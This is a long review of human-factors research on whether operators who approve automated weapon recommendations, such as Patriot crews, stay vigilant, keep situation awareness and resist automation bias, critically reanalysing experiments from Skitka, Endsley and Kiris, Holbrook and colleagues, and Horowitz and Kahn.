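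Researchers are still studying what causes the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering, which resembles the lapses that researchers find in long watches. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyze the effect as a shift in criterion, the amount of evidence people require before they report a target. Either explanation would mean that an approver who missed an error could have recognized it, and so may have less excuse than one who faced an error that nobody could see.

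### From the laboratory to a weapons crew

Some psychologists doubt that the vigilance decrement is as common at work as in experiments. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes Peter Hancock's argument that laboratory displays cause it by boring people and taking away their sense of control. Joel Warm and his colleagues reply that automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is. Even if Hancock is right, his argument is not very reassuring about weapon approvers, because one with a single button and hours between alerts has about as little to do, and as little control, as a participant watching Mackworth's clock.

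*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, from 2024, counts 608 vigilance studies in the Medline database, only four of them conducted in real working conditions. Two of the four involved radar. One reported a decrement after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft, but it gave few details of its methods and omitted the number of participants. The other mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decrement among 16 operators. That sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, so the critics have not shown that the decrement disappears at work, and no one has shown how large it is there.

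Military watches are often longer than the experiments. When the National Research Council chapter appeared, US Army doctrine called for tank crews to wait at the edge of a battle zone for up to 72 hours before combat. Most of the decline in performance within a single watch comes early, but sleep loss adds to it. In a simulated radar task, people detected every target after six hours awake and 70 percent after 66 hours. Team members can cover for one another, but in monitoring experiments some teams did better than a lone observer, some did no better, and at least one did worse.

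The effect of higher stakes is also uncertain. Nobody can reproduce in a laboratory the fear of killing an airliner's passengers, which may well sharpen attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. But the wartime radar observers still missed submarines while searching for a deadly enemy, and Mackworth's warning about a danger zone did not help.

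Clock-watching experiments differ most from weapon approval in what the person must notice. A weapon system usually announces its recommendation, so the approver's task is to recognize when a clearly displayed recommendation is wrong, often by judging symbols or recalling outside information, rather than to spot a faint blip. Of the 138 conditions that See and colleagues pooled, only 39 used symbols such as digits, and only four of those presented them at a slow pace, which in that literature can still mean an event every few seconds. Clock-watching experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether an approver will recognize a wrong recommendation, but better evidence about whether the approver will have kept up with the surrounding traffic enough to judge it.

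An approver's expectations may matter more than fatigue. Vigilance researchers have found that people learn in practice how often to expect a signal and keep that expectation in later watches. A Patriot crew that had practiced mostly against real missiles could therefore still expect few wrong calls in a sky full of friendly aircraft, even before boredom or tiredness set in.

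## Experiments on losing and regaining the picture under automation

An approver who suspects that the machine is wrong still has to work out what is happening and intervene. People who have been watching automation do a task tend to be slower or worse at this than people who have been doing the task themselves. Human factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley, the engineer whose definition of situation awareness Hawley uses, divides it into difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty understanding its state. Vigilance experiments mainly test detection, while experiments that make people take over from automation also test understanding.

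### Deciding without the machine

Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions either alone or with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. Depending on the condition, the program recommended a choice, carried out its choice if the person consented, carried it out unless the person vetoed it, or ran the whole task itself. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

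People who had worked with more automation generally took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept some part in the decisions coped better than those whose program had done everything. The groups did not differ reliably in how hard they found the work. When Endsley and Kiris questioned participants about the situation during the task, those under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who had decided alone, but they understood less of what the facts meant.

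An approver could lose the picture in the same way. A Patriot operator might know a track's speed, height and heading without realizing that together they indicate a friendly fighter returning to base.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do. Participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment also had no other task but still lost understanding, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation.

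Endsley and Kiris considered several others, including *passive processing*. Someone who has to choose a route must compare the options and relate the facts to one another, whereas someone who watches a program choose can just read what is on the screen. This is consistent with memory research showing that people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read.

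Another explanation is missing feedback, because automation can hide the signs of a problem. In 2001 an Air Transat airliner leaked fuel over the Atlantic while an automatic system moved fuel forward from the tail, which delayed the imbalance warning that might have alerted the pilots. The last explanation is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause of their result. Their short experiment gave people little time to lose a skill, so it is a poor test of skill loss as an explanation. Lapsed skill could matter much more for approvers who have gone months without classifying a track themselves.

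Endsley and Kaber got more mixed results in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a control task that kept changing as people worked. As expected, people recovered less well from automation failures when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. But participants with more automation tended to have better situation awareness. Automation can free people to look around, at least for a while. Kaber and Endsley later found that this benefit disappeared once people had other tasks, as a weapons crew usually does.

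### Pooling eighteen experiments

Single experiments gave conflicting results, so researchers combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates more of the four stages of a task, or automates a given stage more fully. The researchers were testing the *lumberjack effect*, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It predicts that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails.

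Most of the published experiments did not report how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and again by result. They treated two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1.

Suppose an experiment has three conditions and only the most automated one differs significantly from the others. Of the three pairs of conditions, two have the same order when ranked by automation and by result, and one is tied on the result, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82. If all three conditions differed significantly and in the same order as their level of automation, τ would be 1.

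| Outcome | Experiments where it rose with automation | No clear change | Experiments where it fell | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

The benefit while the automation works is the most consistent result. The harm after a breakdown is less consistent and rests on nine experiments, and the evidence on awareness is weaker still. The method also ignores the size of each effect, so a half-second delay and a half-minute delay can produce the same τ. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show how much slower an approver would be.

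The awareness result has a further weakness. Few experiments measured awareness directly, for instance by freezing the task and questioning participants, so the researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. That inference may often be right, but because the pooled figure partly relies on it, the figure can't independently confirm that people follow wrong advice because they have lost awareness.

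The researchers then looked at six experiments that compared an aid that only gathered or interpreted information with one that also chose an action. The trade-off looked much sharper in these experiments. The average τ for performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps people engaged with the situation, and that they are much more vulnerable when a machine chooses for them.

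However, the figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, the only ones that measured performance after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1.00. One of the two comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, which describes an older hope that a medium degree of automation would give most of the benefit while keeping people in the loop. The meta-analysis found no such safe middle level, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

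If the boundary between informing and choosing is real, approval by consent falls on the choosing side, because a weapon that recommends an engagement has already chosen an action and the operator only accepts or refuses it. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are both on that side. A system that showed a track's history and identification signals without recommending anything would only inform the operator, but it would leave them much more to do in a missile attack.

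The experiments also involve a different kind of failure from the one a weapon approver faces. The meta-analysis measures how well people do a task by hand after the aid has stopped working, and they usually know that it has stopped. The approver's aid is still running but wrong, so the approver must first notice the error. But an approver who notices it has an easier job, because stopping a launch takes one action while running a process by hand takes many.

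### Weapon release and air traffic control

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) studied a task closer to weapon use. Pilots did simulated targeting by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots steered less accurately by hand, but they responded faster when monitoring under partial automation than under full automation. On this basis, the paper recommends that pilots keep control of the final release.

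This is evidence that people stay more alert when they have to release the weapon than when they watch the machine release it. It doesn't follow that they judge targets better, because a pilot who responds quickly and accepts every identification the computer makes would also do well on this measure.

Air traffic control also resembles air defense in that controllers must keep a picture of many moving aircraft and spot the few that matter. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants in a simulation used automation that helped detect conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Sometimes the automation failed to deal with a conflict and the participant had to prevent it. Participants with the lower degree of automation resolved these conflicts faster, in line with the meta-analysis.

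Such simulations, including those of tracking ships from a submarine, usually make the automation fail at random, so participants can learn how often it errs but not when to expect an error. Real operators may be able to predict some errors. A radar crew, for example, might learn that its software misreads certain aircraft in certain conditions, and watch more closely at those times. If so, these experiments probably make taking over from automation look harder than it is.

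Experiments probably make taking over look easier than it is in one respect, because most include several failures in one session. Merlo and colleagues (2000) found that people often miss the first failure and then get better at catching the rest. An approver may meet a wrong recommendation only once in a tour of duty, so the relevant result is how people handle the first failure. Only a handful of experiments have tested that separately.

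### The dispute over trained operators

The participants in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning already doubted that such results apply to complex work. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex technologies differ in kind and not just in degree.

Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the trade-off among professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed nuclear operating crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a power plant. The crews carried out test procedures in four conditions, one manual and three with different degrees of automation from a computerized system. In each scenario a valve in the plant's pressure relief system stuck open. More automation did not lower the crews' workload or make them worse at handling the fault, and their situation awareness went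 up.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed but the computerized aid did not. The lumberjack effect concerns people whose aid stops working or gives bad advice, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators which plant parameters were important. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

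The study also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With only eight crews, a standard test comparing two conditions would detect a moderate difference (0.5 standard deviations) about one time in four, and a large one (0.8 standard deviations) about half the time. The operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's study also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight.

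Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. They have a point that the small number of crews doesn't explain everything, since it can hide a real effect but doesn't readily explain why awareness rose. The doubtful measure of awareness is a better explanation. Each crew also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it could hardly have surprised them after the first.

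The objection about what failed matters most for weapons. When Patriot labels a friendly aircraft a missile, the approver gets bad advice, and the nuclear experiment did not test how trained crews respond to bad advice. Its results are better evidence that experienced crews can keep up with working automation in a job where they follow written procedures.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested twenty experienced air traffic controllers with an automated conflict detector. When the detector worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than they did by hand, but the difference was small enough that it could easily have been chance. The controllers always used the unreliable detector last, after they had practiced with the simulation, which could have hidden some of the drop in performance.

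Valerie Gawron listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and in about 15 of them the crew had lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing. Professional pilots can evidently fall out of the loop, with grave results. But we can't tell from a list of flights that went wrong how often this happens, or whether the same crews would have done better with less automation.

### When the operator has seconds to intervene

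A delay in understanding has different consequences under consent and veto. Suppose, using invented figures, that software announces an engagement against a friendly aircraft and fires 12 seconds later unless the operator stops it. An operator who has followed the traffic needs ten seconds to veto the shot: three to read the track, six to compare it with known flight routes and one to press the button. An operator who is out of the loop needs four more seconds to work out which aircraft this could be, so the veto comes two seconds too late. The aircraft is then lost unless the operator can abort the missile in flight.

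Under approval by consent, the same delay would spare the friendly aircraft, but the defense would start late if the track were a real missile. The choice of mode therefore determines which of these errors an operator who has lost the picture will make.

An operator's awareness before the alert matters more when time is short. Sethumadhavan (2009) and Clark and colleagues (2017) found that people with better situation awareness took over from automation faster. An operator with a minute might rebuild the picture from the screen and a radio call, but one with 12 seconds has to rely mostly on a picture formed beforehand. The evidence from Endsley and Kiris suggests that the operator is most likely to be missing an understanding of what the facts on the screen mean.

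Few experiments have directly tested a veto arrangement, in which the software acts unless the operator objects. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) included one in a study of people supervising several unmanned aircraft. Operators did worse in that condition, particularly when plans changed often. But there were only three people in each condition, none of them experienced, and a difference that large would arise by chance about seven times in 100 if the automation had no effect. The studies on both sides of the dispute over trained operators don't settle the question for people who approve engagements, since none gave a professional crew a wrong recommendation to fire and a few seconds to stop it.

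## Simulated command-and-control experiments on following a decision aid

Researchers can give students wrong advice in a simulator, but they can hardly give a crew a wrong recommendation to fire a real missile. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared the errors people made in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Much of the later research on automation bias builds on this experiment.

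### Wrong advice beside correct gauges

The psychologist Linda Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates worked alone at a personal computer. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they did not respond to a gauge within ten seconds, it returned to normal and the event counted as missed.

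Half the participants also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned participants that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right. Anyone who doubted the aid could check it against another part of the screen.

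| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no instructions |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce. Those without it missed 3 percent of the same events, so the aid made people less watchful. Participants with the aid followed about two thirds of its six wrong instructions. Only one participant followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

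Participants guessed, on average, that the aid gave the right instruction 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed it when they should not have. An approver who knows a weapon system's error rate, or even overestimates it, may therefore still fail to check its recommendations. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

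Participants with the aid still did better on average than the unaided group. They handled about 11 more events correctly where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. The 1999 article reports that the unaided group did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but, by the figures in the NASA report, not of all 100 events together. The aid therefore helped if every event counts the same. But an engagement approver is there mainly to catch the machine's failures, and the aided participants did much worse on those.

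### Whether people looked at the gauges

The experiment doesn't show whether participants never looked at the correct gauges or looked at them and believed the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias.

Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined that they were flying an airliner and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed the other engine failing. The dilemma came from the 1992 simulator study in which most pilots followed the wrong checklist. Each student made 18 choices, and each time the researchers told them how often the computer and the gauges were right.

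The students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no clear preference for the computer. A second group of 69 students imagined a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and they showed no overall preference either. Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have generally failed to check the other sources, rather than checked them and discounted what they saw.

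Her evidence for this is indirect. The students read both reports side by side, with percentages attached, and had no joystick or ten-second limit. Someone who credits a gauge on paper might still discount it under pressure. In the airliner scenario, some people also leaned consistently toward the computer and others toward the gauges, which the averages do not show. Forming an independent judgment does not always protect people either, as Rosbach's pathologists showed.

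### A second person and an order to check

A commander worried about automation bias might put a second soldier at the console or order the crew to verify every recommendation. Skitka tested versions of both measures with 144 students on the same flight task, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the screen and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

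Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no significant effect. Students told in training that they *could* check the aid followed 3.84 wrong instructions, and those told that they *must* check it followed 3.31, but this difference could be due to chance.

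The only thing that helped was training that described automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, significantly fewer than the other two groups. That was still more than four in ten of the wrong instructions they were given, and the training did not reduce the number of events they missed.

Professional pilots flying in two-person crews were also prone to automation bias in a parallel NASA simulator study, according to Skitka. That study didn't test pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

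### Choosing targets for missiles

Controllers can redirect newer versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile in flight. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a simulation by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain in which operators supervised eight, 12 or 16 Tomahawks at once. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, whether new targets arrived slowly or quickly. The experiment tested workload, not how people respond to bad advice, but an overloaded operator has little chance to check a recommendation.

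Cummings and a colleague then showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed each missile's capabilities and each mission's requirements and did some simple filtering. The other presented the same information graphically, with a search algorithm that narrowed the choices. Users generally found the first display too much work, but they felt that the second left out detail they needed to understand the problem. These were preliminary opinions, and people don't always perform best with the display they prefer.

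In *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, Leidheiser (2016) adapted a simple targeting task that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used in 2007. The participants were 40 students and 42 older adults with an average age of 70. They saw a grid with three enemy units, three friendly units and some distractors, and had to pick the enemy unit and friendly unit that were closest together. They also had to watch for a radio call sign. Students had ten seconds for each decision and older adults had 20.

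Each participant used two aids. The *information aid* listed the distances for all nine possible pairs. The *decision aid* showed only the three closest pairs, ranked with the closest at the top. Both were right on 80 percent of trials and displayed wrong distances on the rest.

| Group and aid | Correct choices, aid right | Correct choices, aid wrong | Seconds, aid right | Seconds, aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
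| Students, information aid | 63% | 40% | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Students, decision aid | 80% | 44% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Older adults, information aid | 62% | 39% | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Older adults, decision aid | 73% | 44% | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Participants took no longer when the aid was wrong, which suggests that they seldom noticed. The decision aid made them faster and, when it was right, more accurate. When it was wrong, they did about as well with it as with the information aid, and the small difference in the decision aid's favor could easily have been due to chance. Accuracy with the decision aid started higher, so it fell further when the aid was wrong. Among students, it fell 36 points with the decision aid and 23 points with the information aid.

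Leidheiser had no group without an aid, so the results can't show whether wrong advice made people perform worse than they would have alone. Guessing among nine pairs would be correct 11 percent of the time. He also dropped every trial on which the participant ran out of time, which would exclude trials where someone suspected an error and was still checking the map.

### Why a recommendation can do more harm than organized information

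Someone using a list of nine distances has to compare them to find the smallest, and while doing so may notice that two units listed as far apart are next to each other on the map. A ranked list encourages the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described, because the user can act on the first line without going back to the map. If the right pair isn't among the three on the list, the user has to start again from the map with less time left. A single recommendation makes this worse because it shows no alternatives.

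Leidheiser's result does not fit this explanation well, because people did no worse with the ranked list when it was wrong. This may be because he made the distances themselves wrong, so both aids presented the same bad data, and carefully comparing nine wrong distances doesn't help much. Organized information should protect people better when the data are right but the machine's conclusion is wrong.

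An approver who sees a track's speed and height may notice that they do not fit the label "missile". But if the radar shows an object that does not exist, those measurements will mislead the approver as much as the label would.

The kind of error may also explain why Leidheiser's result differs from the sharp trade-off in the pooled experiments.

### The reliability paradox

In an experiment reported in *Automated decision aids*, people judged whether simulated aircraft were on course to come too close to each other, either unaided or with an aid that was right 75 or 95 percent of the time. They made more errors with wrong advice than with no advice. The 95 percent aid influenced their choices more than the 75 percent aid did, and they trusted it more.

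The *reliability paradox* is that the more reliable a machine is, the less likely people are to catch any given error it makes. Participants who correctly rejected wrong advice also took longer than they did on comparable decisions without an aid. An approver with only seconds to veto a launch would need that extra time.

Part of the paradox is sound reasoning. Take the invented operator with ordinary orders from the first section, who alone has a d′ of 1.7. Suppose that this operator's errors are unrelated to the machine's and that a proportion r of the machine's "hostile" calls are right. If the operator regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad, they should refuse a call only when their own evidence for "friendly" outweighs the odds that the machine is right, r/(1 − r). The share of the machine's wrong calls that they refuse is then

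Φ(d′/2 − ln[r/(1 − r)]/d′)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. The first term is where the operator would draw the line without the machine, and the second is how far the machine's record moves it.

| Machine's "hostile" calls that are right | Share of wrong calls refused | Wrong calls approved, per 100 calls | Right calls refused, per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57% | 10.6 | 5.1 |
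| 95% | 18% | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 3% | 1.0 | under 0.1 |

Without the machine, this operator would recognize 80 percent of friendly aircraft. With a machine that is right 95 percent of the time, they reject only 18 percent of its wrong calls, even though they reason perfectly. Catching few of the machine's errors is therefore not proof of automation bias.

Better evidence changes this more than greater suspicion does. The same operator, with the extra source of information and a d′ of 2.6, would refuse 55 percent of the wrong calls from the 95 percent machine. An operator without that source, ordered to treat one mistaken engagement as ten times worse than one missed missile, would refuse 68 percent of the wrong calls but also 11 percent of the right ones, some of which would be real missiles.

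The students in Skitka's experiment had no such excuse, because they knew that their gauges were always right. Anyone who checked the gauges and reasoned perfectly would have refused all six wrong instructions.

People also combine a machine's advice with their own evidence less well than the ideal operator does. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The two more accurate aids improved people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell signals from non-signals. But earlier studies had found that people with an aid fell well short of the best sensitivity possible.

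Professionals also perform worse when automation is imperfect. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. Their performance on the main task got significantly worse when the automation was imperfect, a clearer decline than Metzger and Parasuraman had found. There was weak evidence that controllers did slightly worse when the automation tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms.

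### What a simulator leaves out

In a simulator, the researcher knows which recommendations are wrong and decides who receives them. The researcher can therefore tell whether an aid caused an error, and can count the errors that nobody noticed. After a real engagement, investigators may never learn that a recommendation was right only by luck.

The experiments reproduce time pressure fairly well. Cummings and colleagues write that operators of Patriot in automatic mode have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, and Skitka's participants had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. But a Patriot operator has to identify an aircraft in that time, and may need to reach someone by radio, while Skitka's students only had to look at a gauge.

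Unlike two students sharing a screen, a weapons crew also has ranks, standing orders and a headquarters that may already have told it what to expect. A junior operator might follow a wrong recommendation because refusing it means contradicting a superior, an effect the student experiments could not detect. A good crew might also catch errors that a pair of strangers would miss.

Above all, a student who followed a wrong instruction lost nothing and hurt nobody. Real stakes might make an approver more attentive, but fear of an incoming missile could also make them accept the recommendation faster. Later experimenters have tried to raise the stakes by presenting the choice as a decision to kill.

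## Threat-identification experiments with civilians and military cadets

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) first showed participants pictures of children, of a drone firing a missile and of the destruction after a strike. Participants then directed a simulated armed drone to 12 sites, some held by violent extremists and others by civilian allies. The researchers told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

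### Random advice from a robot

At each site, the participant saw eight gray aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a checkmark for enemies and four with a tilde for allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The participant rated their confidence in the answer, and then a robot gave its opinion. The participant could then change the answer, and finally chose whether to fire.

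The robot told participants that it was programmed to process such images, that it could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. In fact it processed no images. It disagreed with the participant's first answer in half the trials, whether or not the answer was right.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with either a life-sized robot or a projection of it. They reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy after the robot disagreed was only 53.8 percent, close to chance. Their decision about whether to fire went against their first identification in 61.9 percent of disagreements. Because the robot disagreed in only half of the 12 trials, accuracy across all trials dropped less, by about nine percentage points.

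The second experiment, with 423 adults online, produced larger effects. Participants reversed 67.3 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Holbrook and colleagues also varied how human the robot seemed. Reversals were about as common with a humanoid that talked and gestured (67.9 percent) as with a box of cameras that spoke the same lines (68.9 percent), and only slightly less common when the box showed its verdict as text (65.1 percent). The text version is closest to what a weapon console would display.

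Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people took the task seriously, and suggest that unreliable advice may be less effective at persuading people to harm than to hold back.

### Nothing to check the robot against

Participants could study the returned photograph for as long as they liked, but it contained no clue to the missing symbol, which they had seen for less than a second and had to recall. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, because the researchers wanted to model decisions whose outcome is unknown at the time.

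Twelve trials were too few for students to tell from the frequent disagreement that the robot's answers were random. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the student's, would have disagreed with a typical student in about four trials, compared with six for the random robot. But it would still have disagreed six or more times with about one student in six, and students did not know how accurate they were themselves.

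With that hypothetical good robot, reversing 58 percent of disagreements would have raised accuracy from 72 to about 82 percent. Switching hurt the students' accuracy because the advice was worthless, which they could not know. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. In both experiments, participants who switched had been less confident in their first answer than those who did not.

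Jovchevski and colleagues call someone biased only if that person had accessible contrary evidence. A faint memory hardly counts as such evidence, so "overtrust" is a harsh word for many of these switches. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when an engagement approver has only a weak impression to weigh against the machine's verdict. Most people in that position followed the machine, although its verdicts were not based on any information about the target.

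Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their results can't show that people defer more to robots than to other people. Work on simpler judgments suggests a more ordinary explanation for the deference. In an experiment by Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024), 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's estimate and then revised their own. A model in which people averaged the two estimates fitted best. "Enemy" and "ally" can't be averaged, so people who give a machine's judgment about as much weight as their own might switch to its answer in a large share of disagreements.

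### An aircraft task in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave participants more information. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents used a set of identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds with clear images, no time limit and immediate feedback.

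Respondents then completed ten real rounds, in which features were partly or wholly hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Half the descriptions presented the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and the others presented it as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

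Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This is not directly comparable with the far higher rates Holbrook and colleagues found, because it includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer and gave no reason to change. On a question with two possible answers, advice that is right half the time will match the first answer about half the time. If respondents almost never abandoned an answer the adviser had confirmed, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements.

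People with a middling amount of knowledge and experience of AI had the highest predicted chance of switching after AI advice, at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much.

Switching is a poor measure of automation bias, however, because someone who switches after correct advice fixes a mistake. Comparing the switches that fixed an error with those that created one is more informative. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that fixed an error rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as knowledge of AI increased. Respondents who knew more about AI may have been better at choosing which advice to take.

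### The same task at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave this task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, so a respondent could catch wrong advice by comparing the image with the guide.

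| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The table gives two error rates for each group, calculated over different sets of rounds. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could be misled. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a statistical model of only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, so they better show how an approver handles a machine's error. They are about twice as high because about half the advice was wrong.

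Even the higher rates include rounds in which the respondent's first answer was already wrong and the AI's wrong advice confirmed it. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and the matched public got 52 percent. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up about 11 percent of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public gave up about 35 percent. These estimates are rough because the practice images were clearer, but they suggest the published rates understate the gap between the groups.

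Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. The rejection rate appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the respondent's first answer. The AI gave advice in about 45 percent of rounds, so 702 people completing five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,580 rounds with advice, and the paper reports 1,592. The same calculation for cadets gives about 519, and the paper reports 516. Counting only the rounds in which the AI disagreed would have roughly halved these totals.

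Correct advice made up about half of each total, so the 229 supposed rejections by cadets would amount to nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, which is hard to believe of people who usually knew the answer. If cadets were as accurate as in the practice rounds, they were already right in about 200 of the 229 and had no answer to change. On the same assumption, cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the public about four fifths. Small changes in the assumptions would change these estimates a lot. Even so, the reported similarity is not good evidence that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, or that either was more prone to aversion than to automation bias.

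### Whether military training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in warfighting and in working with AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they say they cannot prove it. They did not assign anyone to receive training or test cadets before and after it. Their regression also gives the explanation little support, because neither knowledge and experience of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice after they controlled for whether someone was a cadet. If lessons about AI were the reason, people with more of that background should have made fewer errors.

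Practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. The matched public sample got 52 percent right on clear, untimed images, where guessing would give 50 percent. People who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer against an adviser they are told is well tested. Cadets could do the task, so they had more reason to resist the adviser. Individual practice scores did not predict errors in the regression, but five rounds are a crude measure of one person's skill.

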